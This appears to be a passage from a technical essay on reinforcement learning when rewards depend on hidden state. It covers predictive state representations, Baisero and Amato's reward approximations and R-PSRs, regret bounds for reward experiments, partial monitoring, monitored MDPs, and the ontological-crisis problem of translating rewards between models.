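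A semi-instrumental reward also depends on the history, so it needs a separate experiment for each history. By Theorem 1, every history h has its own terminable policy and reporting rule, which together measure the reward of the current predictive state given h.

Suppose the reward on the two-bit box is x if the last lever pulled was A, and y if it was B. The agent should press X if it remembers pulling A, and Y if it remembers pulling B. If it has forgotten, it can't tell which button to press, and pressing the wrong one destroys the bit it needed. If it tossed a coin to choose a button and reported the bit it saw, it would measure (x + y)/2, which is a different reward. So the agent needs to remember only which lever it pulled last, which is one bit of its history.

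Kosoy's robot, which sorts gold and silver balls by weight, can choose its experiment from its current observation alone. Kosoy describes what the robot sees as a label whose physical meaning it doesn't know, and the robot can learn that meaning by weighing a ball. Unlike opening Clippy's shutter, weighing a gold ball leaves it intact, and any other gold ball of the same size would work just as well. If the scale has a typical random error of 10 grams, averaging 25 weighings reduces the error to 2 grams. Once the robot knows which metal is heavier, it can sort the remaining balls by sight.

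## What happens when a task's reward fails the condition?

No experiment can measure a reward that fails the column condition, but a designer can still replace it with the closest reward that passes and hope the agent behaves sensibly. Baisero and Amato tried this on classic POMDP problems. In most of the failing problems they could solve, the replacement reward led to a much worse policy, and in one the policy was worse than acting at random.

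### Half a reward at each end

In the load/unload corridor, an agent picks up items at the left end and drops them off at the right end, carrying only one at a time. Its only actions are "left" and "right", and loading and unloading happen automatically. It earns 1 for loading when it arrives empty-handed and 1 for unloading when it arrives with an item. The best policy is to shuttle back and forth, which earns a reward every four steps. With the problem's discount factor of 0.95, the value of this policy is 1/(1 − 0.95⁴), or about 5.4, when the agent is about to collect a reward.

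A PSR can't represent this reward, because no test shows whether the agent is carrying an item. Any reward computed from the predictions must be the same for both hidden states of a cell. At the loading end, the true reward is 1 without an item and 0 with one, so the best approximation is 1/2 in both cases. It is also 1/2 at the unloading end.

Under this approximation, an agent at either end can keep pushing against the wall and earn 1/2 on every step, for a total of 10. Shuttling earns 1/2 on every fourth step, for a total of about 2.7. A planner that uses the approximate reward therefore sends the agent to one end and keeps it there.

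Baisero and Amato ran this policy from random starting states. Its true return was 0.6, against 4.5 for the right policy, shuttling, and 1.2 for random actions. Under the approximate reward, the order is reversed, with 9.1 for standing still, 4.0 for random actions and 2.6 for shuttling. The agent earns the 0.6 on its way to the wall. If it starts empty-handed and walks to the left end, for example, it earns 1 for loading and then nothing more. Random actions do better because the agent sometimes wanders to the other end.

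The agent could have kept track of its load. Once it has visited either end, it is carrying an item exactly when the last end it visited was the left one. According to a comment in the problem's source file, one bit of memory is enough to act optimally. A belief state keeps this bit, but a PSR discards it because no prediction depends on it. The agent has to know the rules in advance, though, since no observation in the corridor could confirm that items are loaded on the left and unloaded on the right.

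### The projection behind the approximation

The approximation is a least-squares fit. It chooses the weights w that minimize the squared difference between Uw and the true rewards R, added up over all hidden states. The solution is

w = U⁺R = (UᵀU)⁻¹UᵀR,

the same formula that gives the exact weights when the condition holds. Multiplying by U turns the weights back into a reward for each hidden state:

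R̃ = UU⁺R.

R̃ is the orthogonal projection of R onto the space of rewards that pass, so the difference R − R̃ is perpendicular to every column of U. In load/unload, a reward passes exactly when it is equal within each pair, so the projection averages R over each pair.

The weights themselves are hard to interpret. One core set for load/unload consists of these five tests:

- "left" shows the loading end
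- "right" shows the corridor
- "right" shows the unloading end
- "right" shows the corridor, then "left" shows the loading end
- "left" shows the corridor, then "right" shows the corridor

The tests' weights are −1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. The paper prints these numbers in an order that doesn't match its list of tests. Hardly anyone would guess from these weights that the agent will stand still. Baisero and Amato recommend computing R̃ as a check, because it directly shows the reward for each hidden state.

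In the two-bit box, the projection removes a multiple of (1, −1, −1, 1). The reward for differing bits becomes 1/2 in all four states, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. The reward for two 1s becomes −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 for the states 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each value is off by only 1/4, but the approximation gives both levers an average reward of 1/4, when lever A truly earns 1/2 on average and lever B earns 0.

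The fit also gives every hidden state equal weight, however often the agent visits it. An agent that shuttles always reaches the loading end empty-handed and earns 1 there, while an agent that stands still there earns 0 after its first step. The approximate reward of 1/2 is wrong for both. Baisero and Amato acknowledge that concentrating on the histories an agent can reach should reduce the error, but they say those histories are rarely known in advance. Even if they were known, no reward based on the predictions could give the two agents different values at the loading end.

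### The 63 problems

The study covers 63 problems. Sixty come from Cassandra's online collection of POMDPs, and the other three are load/unload, float/reset and heaven/hell. Eight of the 63, or about 13 percent, fail the condition.

For these eight problems, Baisero and Amato measured the largest difference between the true and approximate rewards across all states and actions. The relative error is this difference divided by the size of the largest true reward. They then planned by value iteration, which computes the best policy for one remaining step, then for two, and so on. Value iteration converged in reasonable time on six of the eight. The last four columns of the table give the true returns of random actions and of three planned policies. The "repaired PSR" also stores expected rewards, as explained below.

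| Problem | Largest error | Relative error | Random | True rewards | Approximate rewards | Repaired PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – | – | – |
| heaven/hell | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| iff | 48.93 | 0.75 | – | – | – | – |
| line4-2goals | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| load/unload | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| paint | 1.33 | 1.33 | −4.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
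| parr | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| stand-tiger | 65.0 | 0.65 | −122.3 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 49.8 |

The paper reports 1,000 runs of 100 steps for each policy, but the instructions for its code (*rl rpsr*, Baisero and Amato, 2021) give 100 runs of 1,000 steps. The difference hardly matters for load/unload, because with a discount factor of 0.95, steps after the 100th add less than 1 percent to the return.

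None of the errors is small. A reward of zero everywhere would have a relative error of 1, so by this measure the approximation is no better than a zero reward in 4x3 and heaven/hell, and worse in paint. This can happen because the fit minimizes the total squared error rather than the largest error.

Planning with the approximate rewards gave a worse policy on five of the six problems. On three of them, random actions scored higher under the approximate rewards than the truly optimal policy did. In stand-tiger, for instance, random actions scored −122.7 and the optimal policy scored −151.1.

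Baisero and Amato call the damage catastrophic, which is fair for heaven/hell, load/unload, paint and stand-tiger but too strong for parr, where the agent still got 92 percent of the best return. The 13 percent is a weak guide to how often real tasks fail, because the collection contains small problems that researchers wrote to test planning algorithms. Anyone who writes such a problem decides how much of the reward depends on what the agent can observe.

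### Reward error and policy error

The relative error is 0.5 in both load/unload and parr, but the planned agent loses 87 percent of the best return in load/unload and 8 percent in parr. In line4-2goals, the relative error is higher, at 0.75, but the agent loses nothing because all four policies in the test earn the same return, 0.4. Under the approximate rewards, the return is 4.0 for all four, ten times too high, so the error doesn't favor any policy.

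Planning depends only on how policies compare under a reward. Adding 100 to every reward creates a large error but changes no decisions, while an error of 1/4 in the two-bit box is enough to hide the difference between its levers.

A small error does still limit the damage. If the approximate reward is off by at most ε in every state, it misjudges any policy's total by at most ε/(1 − γ). It may overrate the policy it chooses by this much and underrate the best policy by as much again, so the loss is at most

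2ε/(1 − γ).

For load/unload, with ε = 1/2 and γ = 0.95, the bound on the loss is 20. The best policy earns only 4.5, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 percent, ε would have to be about 0.011. The bound also grows with γ, since small errors on every step add up over a longer future. Baisero and Amato use reward error as a stand-in for policy error only because measuring policy error directly would require solving the whole planning problem. They warn that a small reward error can accompany a large policy error, or the reverse.

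### Storing expected rewards with the predictions

Baisero and Amato's own remedy is the reward-predictive state representation, or R-PSR. A PSR stores the predictions of tests, while an R-PSR stores the values of what they call intents. An intent is a test q followed by one more action z. Its value after a history h is the probability that the test succeeds, multiplied by the expected reward for then taking the action:

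r(qz | h) = p(q | h) · R(hq, z).

With an empty test, an intent's value is the expected reward for taking action z now. To include ordinary predictions, Baisero and Amato add a fictitious action that gives a reward of 1 in every state and that the agent can never take. An intent that ends in this action has the same value as the prediction of its test.

An R-PSR otherwise works like a PSR. The search is for core intents instead of core tests, and the update rule keeps the same form. An R-PSR never needs more core intents than the POMDP has states, and it can represent the rewards of any finite POMDP exactly. In the experiments, its policies matched those planned with the true rewards on all six problems, apart from small random differences in the measured returns.

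An R-PSR usually has to store more numbers than a PSR. For load/unload, the search finds nine core intents, compared with five core tests, which removes most of the saving over the ten hidden states. In the two-bit box with the reward for differing bits, the rank rises from 3 to 4. The stored vector is then (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) after lever A and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1) after lever B, where the last number is the expected reward, so two histories that no policy can tell apart now have different states.

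In the experiments, that last number comes from the POMDP, which lists the reward of every hidden state. Baisero and Amato also mention that rewards might be available during training but not afterwards, as in a simulator whose designer can read both bits. They leave learning core intents from data to future work.

An R-PSR therefore helps only a planner that already has the right rewards. Suppose someone builds an R-PSR for a box where lever B makes the bits differ, but the agent then operates a box with the levers wired the opposite way. The agent will pull B forever and receive no reward, and no observation will ever contradict its stored expected reward of 1.

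### Making the reward an observation

Another remedy is to show the agent its reward on every step. James, Singh and Littman do this in *Planning with Predictive State Representations* by treating the reward as part of the observation, so that a test specifies a sequence of rewards as well as ordinary observations. The reward then always meets the condition, because the expected reward for an action is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability, and each probability is a sum of predictions of one-step tests.

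The test problems 4x3 and paint are among the eight that fail when the reward is hidden. With visible rewards, James and colleagues needed 11 core tests for the 11 states of 4x3 and 4 for the 4 states of paint. Both problems then have full rank, so any reward on their states would pass.

Visible rewards can also make a task easier, because the agent can use them to work out its state. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, recommend including rewards in the belief update. They found on several standard problems that this could speed up planning and improve policies. In the two-bit box, an agent that saw its reward would know after one pull which lever makes the bits differ.

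Baisero and Amato object to the remedy of showing the agent its rewards. They regard a reward as a way to rank behaviors, not as part of the environment, and a designer may be able to score an agent during training but not during use. A policy that relies on seeing rewards can't work without them. The remedy therefore assumes that something measures the hidden quantity correctly on every step, for as long as the agent operates.

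### Does a visible reward teach the hidden state?

Showing the reward makes the hidden state relevant to the agent's predictions, but a learning algorithm may still fail to learn that state. In July 2026, Allchin tested this with small machines whose state the experimenter always knows (*When Does Reward Teach State?*).

Each machine reads a sequence of symbols, and each symbol updates its state. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. On each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. At the end, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the machine is in an accepting state (an even count, for parity) and 0 otherwise.

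The random symbols don't depend on the state, so only the final reward does. Without that reward, every state would give the same predictions, and a PSR would merge them all.

Allchin divided the agent's success rate by the best possible rate. In the parity task, an agent that knows the state can always succeed if it controls the last symbol and succeeds half the time otherwise, so the best rate is 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, so it scores 0.5/0.75, or 0.67. Allchin also used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the machine's state from the activity of the agent's neural network. The probe's score is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. The same type of network learned to track the state perfectly when Allchin trained it on the correct states, so a low probe score in the main experiments was not due to a lack of capacity.

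The results depended heavily on the training algorithm. On parity, a weak algorithm called A2C scored 0.66, no better than random play, and the probe recovered almost none of the state. Five times as much training didn't help. A stronger algorithm, PPO, scored about 0.8 with the same amount of training as the original A2C runs, and the probe recovered part of the state. On a machine that checks whether a binary number is divisible by 3, extra training helped A2C, raising its score from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe score rose with it.

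PPO did worse on larger counters, scoring 0.94 on divisibility by 3 but only 0.46 on divisibility by 11. When Allchin also trained the network to predict the true state, the score on divisibility by 11 rose by 0.43. Like an R-PSR, this method needs someone who can supply hidden information during training.

Allchin then tried 153 randomly generated machines. In 103 of them, no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state, so the machine never loses information about its past. PPO failed to learn the state in 86 of these 103, compared with 20 of the other 50. The results changed little with other types of probe and other pass marks.

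A likely reason is that random symbols hide the effect of the agent's early choices. In the parity task, one later random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, whatever the agent did before. Unless the agent already reacts to later symbols, the final reward carries no information about its earlier choices. Allchin proves a version of this for agents that don't react to later symbols, but the proof doesn't cover all of training.

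An agent could in principle earn a high reward through a shortcut without learning the state, but this was rare. Only 2 of the 106 failures scored 0.85 or more, and the median score was 0.48, so most agents that failed to learn the state also did badly at the task. Conversely, one agent scored only 0.41 on a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, even though the probe could read much of the state.

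Unlike in a general POMDP, the state in these experiments follows with certainty from the symbols the agent has seen, so the agent only has to compute and remember it, as in load/unload after the first visit to an end. Allchin says this is not belief tracking. The machines are also small, and Allchin deliberately included many of the kind that turned out to be hard, so the failure rate doesn't apply to tasks in general. All seven machines derived from real records of business and hospital processes were learnable. In a preliminary version with Qwen2.5 language models, no model earned high reward without representing the state, partly because the models already represented some of it before training. The study does show that a final reward that depends on the state is sometimes too weak a signal for standard algorithms to learn that state.

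### Adding a sensor

In Allchin's experiments, letting the agent observe more helped more than anything except training on the true states. For the divisibility-by-5 task, Allchin added a channel that showed the true state one time in ten and random noise otherwise. The average score rose from 0.50 to 0.90, and to 0.93 when the network also had to predict what the channel would show. The true gain may be smaller, because the 0.50 baseline comes from only three training runs and a set of five runs gave 0.72.

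A designer can make a failing reward pass by adding observations to the environment. Suppose the two-bit box gets a new button, Z, that shows 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal, and then redraws both bits. The test "Z shows 1" has the outcome vector (0, 1, 1, 0) and raises the rank to 4, the number of hidden states, so every reward on the two bits now passes. A scale would do the same for load/unload if each reading showed what the agent was carrying at the start of its latest move, before any loading or unloading. A reading on arrival would not be enough, because the agent always leaves the loading end with an item and the unloading end without one, so no later test could show whether it had arrived with an item.

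The button also helps an agent that doesn't know how the levers are wired. The agent can pull A and press Z, and if Z shows 1, A is the lever that makes the bits differ. An R-PSR can't give the agent this information unless someone else already has it. The button needs to work only when the agent presses it, unlike a reward the agent sees on every step.

The sensor has to exist and be accurate, and for some hidden quantities nobody knows how to build one. Using it can also reduce the agent's reward. Once the agent knows the right lever, it earns 1 in every round by pulling it, but each press of Z redraws the bits and lowers its expected reward in the next round to 1/2.

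## How much does an agent lose by having to test for its reward?

The agent has to press button Z only once to learn which lever makes the bits differ. Most experiments are less decisive. If the reports are noisy, or there are many states to evaluate, the agent has to interrupt its work repeatedly, and it can lose reward each time. Theorem 2 of Kosoy's essay limits this loss. As the agent becomes more patient, its regret per round shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of 1 − γ, apart from a logarithmic factor.

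### States with unknown meanings

The theorem covers environments where the agent sees the state but doesn't know what it means, like the robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. The agent knows the rule R(s, θ), which gives the reward of a state s whose predictive state is θ. But θ depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent has to learn, so each hypothesis about them implies its own reward for each state. For every state, the agent also has an experiment whose reports average to that state's reward.

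In the limit as γ approaches 1, the regret per round is at most

C · ∛[(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))],

where C is the same constant for all problems. The other quantities describe the problem:

- t is the longest expected duration of a reward experiment, over all states and environments.
- τ is the most that a bad position can cost. It compares the total rewards that an informed agent can expect from the best and the worst starting state.
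- D₁ is the box-counting dimension of the set of possible reward functions, roughly how many numbers it takes to specify one of them.
- D₂ is the length of the longest sequence of states in which each state's reward could still come as a surprise after the agent has learned the rewards of the earlier ones.

If there are 20 states and each can independently have any reward between 0 and 1, D₁ and D₂ are both 20. If the agent is choosing from a finite list of reward functions, D₁ is 0.

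The bound is useful only if τ is finite, which rules out traps. An agent stuck forever in a state with a reward of 0 loses more and more as γ approaches 1, so τ would be infinite.

The numbers of states and actions affect a term that the formula leaves out because it shrinks faster, like the square root of 1 − γ. Kosoy warns that this term may still matter in practice, because a realistic model can have exponentially many states. The theorem describes a limit and doesn't establish how patient an agent has to be before the formula is a good approximation.

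Kosoy left hidden states to a follow-up essay because they add technical complexity. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't apply to the two-bit box or to Clippy's box of scrap metal.

### Posterior sampling with pauses

Kosoy's algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling, which divides time into episodes. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. If the rewards are visible, the agent can soon tell from the results when a hypothesis is bad.

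Posterior sampling can get stuck when rewards are hidden because, as *Beyond Optimism* explains, the agent may have to take an action it knows is suboptimal to see a reward. Opening Clippy's shutter ruins the metal under every hypothesis, so an agent that always follows the best policy for some hypothesis may never open it. Kosoy therefore makes the agent run a reward experiment after every episode.

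The length of each episode is random, with every whole number from 1 to 2T − 1 equally likely, so the average is T. The experiment could therefore begin at almost any point in the agent's routine. If every episode lasted exactly ten rounds and the routine also repeated every ten rounds, the agent might test the same state every time and learn nothing about the other nine.

The choice of T involves a trade-off. Let n = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the agent. It runs about n/T experiments in that time. Each one costs at most a constant times τ + t, because the agent may earn nothing during the experiment and end up in a bad position afterwards. The cost per round is therefore proportional to 1/T. On the other hand, averaging n/T noisy reports leaves an error of about √(T/n), and acting on wrong estimates costs the agent about that much per round. The two costs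 are of similar size when T is about the cube root of n. Leaving out the constants and logarithms gives:

| Horizon n | Average episode T | Experiments | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 400 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the regret per round requires a horizon eight times as long. If the regret shrank like the square root of 1 − γ instead, four times would be enough. With the logarithm included and a starting horizon of 1,000, the horizon must be nearly eleven times as long in the first case and nearly five times in the second.

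In some problems, the agent loses much less than the bound allows. In the two-button problem with a "look" action, total regret stays below 1 however patient the agent is, because a single look resolves all the agent's uncertainty.

### The stateless case

The most detailed research on how indirect feedback affects regret is on problems without states, known as partial monitoring problems. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. Together they determine a loss and a signal, but the learner sees only the signal. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss it would have had by always picking the best single action.

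Suppose someone tosses a coin under a cup in every round, and the learner doesn't know the coin's bias. It can guess heads or tails, losing 1 if it is wrong, but nobody tells it whether it was right. Or it can skip the guess and look under the cup, which costs a fee c. The fee alone determines how hard the game is:

| Fee for looking | Class | Total regret over n rounds | Longer horizon needed to halve regret per round |
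|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Trivial | 0 | – |
| Up to 1/2 | Easy | About √n | 4 times |
| More than 1/2 | Hard | About n^(2/3) | 8 times |
| Looking is impossible | Hopeless | Proportional to n | No horizon is enough |

A game is hopeless if the signals don't allow the learner to compare its actions. For any two actions a and b that could each be the best, there has to be a table of numbers f such that

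loss(a, x) − loss(b, x) = Σ f(c, signal of c under x)

for every outcome x, where the sum runs over all actions c. This condition is called global observability. It closely resembles the column condition R = Uw, with signals in place of core tests, but it applies only to differences between losses. Suppose the learner in the coin game also pays a hidden fine every round, which is the same whatever it does. It will never know its total loss, but it can still learn which guess is better. The column condition is therefore stricter than learning requires when the hidden part of a reward is out of the agent's control.

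Easy games also satisfy local observability. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) defines this, in substance, as the learner being able to compare two actions using only actions that perform at least as well as those two. The coin game with a fee of 0.6 does not meet this condition. The better guess never has an expected loss above 0.5, so the loss from looking is always at least 0.1 higher.

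This extra loss explains the exponent 2/3. If heads has probability 1/2 + Δ, the learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² looks to detect the bias, and it loses a fixed amount on each look. If it doesn't detect the bias, it loses up to 2Δ per round, or 2Δn in total. The worst case is when these two losses are similar, which happens when Δ is about n^(−1/3) and both are about n^(2/3). In an easy game, an informative action loses only about Δ more than the best one when the decision is close. The loss from learning is then about 1/Δ, the worst Δ is about n^(−1/2), and the total loss is about √n. Over a million rounds, the learner loses about 1,000 in an easy game and about 10,000 in this one, ignoring constant factors.

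It took almost two decades to prove that there are no other classes. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that the regret is either linear or at most of order n^(3/4), according to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012). Bartók and colleagues then found the four classes. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proves the classification for games with two outcomes, except some degenerate ones, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completes it for finite games in which an adversary picks the outcomes. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) finds the same four classes in games where losses and signals depend linearly on an unknown parameter, but leaves open the case of games with a continuous range of actions.

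The classes describe only how regret grows with the horizon. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that the existing bounds for easy games contain a constant that can be arbitrarily large. Over a realistic number of rounds, an easy game could therefore produce more regret than a hard one.

Kosoy's bound on regret per round is of order n^(−1/3), which adds up to n^(2/3) over n rounds, the same exponent as for hard games in partial monitoring. The exponents match because in both cases the agent has to give up reward to run tests that it would otherwise have no reason to run. But partial monitoring has no states, so a test can't leave the learner in a bad position. The classification of partial monitoring games also includes lower bounds, which show that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, while Kosoy proves only an upper bound.

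The worst cases also differ. In partial monitoring, the worst coin depends on n, because its bias is just too small to notice in the time available, whereas Kosoy fixes the prior before letting γ approach 1. If the prior makes every bias equally likely, near-ties are rare, and a learner that looks about √n times and then commits to a guess loses only about √n on average, even with a high fee. The cube root may therefore be too pessimistic for many priors.

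### Paying to see the reward

Kosoy names the problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) as a special case of hers. In that paper, an agent can see its current reward immediately for a fixed fee. The paper's examples are a human who judges the agent's actions and a clinical trial in which measuring a patient's outcome requires an expensive test.

The simplest version is a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. Ordinary bandits are easy in the sense of partial monitoring because choosing an arm also shows its reward, but adding a fee for seeing the reward makes them hard.

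When the number of rounds n is known, the best strategy is to test in every round up to some point and then stop for good. An agent that skips a test has no reason to resume in the next round, because it has learned nothing new and has less time left to use what a test would show. Kosoy's agent spreads its tests evenly, but both strategies use on the order of n^(2/3) tests in the worst case.

Knowing when to stop testing is difficult. One more observation rarely changes which arm looks best, so an agent that considers only the next observation concludes that observation is worthless and stops too early. The exact value of continuing can be calculated for rewards of 0 or 1, but the number of belief states grows like n^(2K) for K arms and n rounds. With six arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10⁴⁸.

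Krueger and colleagues propose the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. It keeps observing rewards as long as the fees for those observations would total less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing to the best arm now. They tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds with fees of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best of the competing methods, but its performance held up better when the fee changed. Some of the competing methods ignored the fee and sometimes did badly as a result.

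An agent that moves between states can lose less by not testing rewards that don't affect its decisions. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so the reward for being there is the same for all policies and, as in the coin game with a hidden fine, only differences matter. In one of Krueger's test environments, a long corridor ends in a fork, and ideally the agent tests only the rewards at the two ends of the fork. If the fork comes early, the agent has more rewards to test. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives an example in which the agent should test every reward, because all of them affect its first choice.

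### Rewards that are visible only sometimes

In a monitored Markov decision process, the monitor that shows or hides the reward may have its own states. The agent might have to walk to a button or wait until an expert is free before it can see the reward, so it also has to plan when to look.

Optimism, a common way to explore, can fail here. An optimistic agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is good until results show otherwise. The corridor in *Beyond Optimism* has a small coin at the left end, near the agent's starting point, and a large coin at the right end. To see its rewards, the agent must push a button that carries a penalty. It values both coins equally highly, so it takes the nearer one without pushing the button. Because it doesn't see how small the reward was, its estimate stays high and it keeps taking the small coin forever.

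*Beyond Optimism* solves this by having the agent explore without using reward estimates. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. If the count for the least-tried combination is too low compared with the natural logarithm of the number of steps taken, the agent goes there and tries it. If "too low" means below the logarithm itself, an agent that has taken a million steps explores only if it has tried some combination fewer than 14 times. It learns how to reach each combination from whether it has arrived, which it can always see.

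Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling compared this method with four others on several small grids and five kinds of monitor, with 100 runs each. It was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Hiding half of the nonzero rewards at random was enough to make pure optimism fail. The proof guarantees that the agent eventually acts optimally and that the share of time it spends exploring goes to zero, but puts no limit on how long the agent takes to find a good policy.

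Kazemipour and colleagues provide such a limit for their pessimistic method, which settles for the gold in the snake-and-treasure example. The method aims for a policy they call minimax-optimal. The agent can't know in advance which rewards will never show, so it alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, it looks for rewards it hasn't seen yet. In "optimize" episodes, it tries to do well while assuming the worst about those rewards.

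The agent gives up on a hidden reward gradually. After N failed attempts to see it, the method puts an upper limit of 1 − e^(−β/N) on the probability that another attempt will succeed, where β sets the level of caution. With β = 3, the limit is 0.26 after 10 failures and 0.03 after 100. Observe episodes also become rarer over time. In the experiments, their total number grew only with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

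With high probability, the policy falls short of the minimax-optimal value by more than ε on at most about

|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. The factor 1/ρ is the price of unreliable monitoring. If a reward shows only 5 percent of the time, the bound is 20 times as high as if it always shows. Kazemipour and colleagues prove in a simpler bandit setting that this factor is essentially unavoidable.

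Halving ε multiplies the bound by eight, as in Kosoy's theorem, but the shared factor isn't evidence of the same trade-off. This bound counts steps with a poor policy rather than adding up losses. The ε³ also appears in the bound for the older method that Kazemipour's group extended, which assumes that all rewards are visible. The newer bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is 100 million times |S||A|H/ρ.

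In practice, the method learned much faster than that. One test used a grid with gold bars worth 0.1, a treasure worth 1, a snake worth −10, and some cells whose rewards the agent could never see. To see the other rewards, the agent had to push a button and then lost 0.2 per step. The method learned to take the shortest safe route to the treasure, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5 percent of the time. If the agent knew from the start how this monitor worked, it needed 30 percent fewer steps on average. The method from *Beyond Optimism* kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards. Across 48 other benchmarks, the new method did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

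The grid was a favorable test for pessimism, because the hidden rewards really were −10, the worst possible value. The older method failed because it started with random guesses about the rewards and could not correct them for those cells. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that it would also eventually find the minimax-optimal policy if it started with pessimistic guesses.

### Learning the predictive state

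All of these results assume that the agent sees the state or that there is only one state. An agent that can't see the state first has to learn how its observations depend on its actions. For a PSR, this means estimating the probabilities of many sequences of observations.

A reset makes this easier because the agent can repeat the same experiment from the same starting point. Suppose it wants to estimate a probability of about 1/2, with a typical error of 0.01, for one sequence of ten actions. It needs about 2,500 runs, or 25,000 steps plus the resets. Without a reset, it can act at random and search its record for stretches in which it happened to take those ten actions. With two actions to choose from, only one stretch in 1,024 matches, so it needs about 2.6 million steps, but the same record provides estimates for all 1,024 sequences.

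Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) use a record of this kind in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*. Their agent picks actions at random, without reacting to what it sees, because reacting would distort the counts. They use the counts to estimate the table of histories and tests, with each row scaled by the probability of its history. They then factor this table into two smaller matrices, which gives a PSR in arbitrary coordinates.

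They then try to recover the hidden states themselves. This requires actions with an invertible transition matrix, meaning that the agent can calculate its old belief from its new one. For such an action, multiplying the PSR's update matrix for one observation by the inverse of the action's overall matrix cancels the transition. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are the probabilities of that observation in each hidden state, and its eigenvectors relate the PSR's coordinates to those states. If two states have the same observation probabilities under all of these actions, their eigenvalues coincide and the method can recover them only as a group.

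The method also assumes that random actions keep leading back to every state, and that the table's rank equals the number of states. The two-bit box fails the rank condition. In a long random record of the box, every button press shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever happened before, so the table has rank 1 and the learner would conclude that the box has a single state.

Shaw and colleagues tested their method on small standard problems, with 100 runs each. Plans based on the recovered models earned about as much reward as plans based on a PSR, as expected, since both make the same predictions. Expectation-maximization, an older way to fit hidden-state models, learned to predict the observations but got the hidden states wrong.

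The recovered states help a designer set a new goal after learning. In one test, the goal was to stay in the middle of a short hallway with noisy observations. An agent that is certain it is in the middle expects the same mix of immediate observations as an agent that has no idea where it is. A planner rewarded for those observations therefore reset its position unnecessarily, while one rewarded for the recovered middle state behaved correctly once it had enough data. In principle, a combination of longer tests would also have worked, because every reward passes the column condition when the rank equals the number of states. But the right weights for the tests are hard to choose without a model of the hidden states.

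No method can always recover the hidden states exactly from such a record. Shaw and colleagues prove this with two models that have three states each. One action, a modified "float", takes the left state to the middle state with probability 0.5 in the first model and about 0.526 in the second. The models still make the same predictions for every sequence of actions, because the second model's middle state behaves like a mixture of the first model's middle state, with probability 0.95, and its right state, with probability 0.05. A designer who wants to reward "the middle state" would have to specify which model's middle state they mean, because no amount of data from the environment could determine it.

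## Can a reward written for one model be carried over to another?

People usually state a goal in terms of a model they understand, but an agent that keeps learning may replace that model with one that has different states. The reward is then undefined for the new states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined in its model by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal is no longer defined.

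The new model can make the same predictions as the old one. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) shows that every POMDP has a counterpart, for any finite number of rounds, in which all the randomness happens at the start, and that no agent could tell the two apart. An agent might switch to such a model for convenience, without any new evidence, and a reward written for the old hidden states would still need translating.

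Defining the reward over the agent's observations would avoid the problem, because the observations stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what the agent does to its environment. A signal the agent receives is only a proxy for this, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

### De Blanc's mapping

De Blanc instead uses a translation φ that gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over the old model's states. The new state's reward is the average of the old rewards under this distribution. He wants φ to depend only on how the models behave, not on what their states are called. If the two models have nearly the same structure, φ should match them up nearly exactly.

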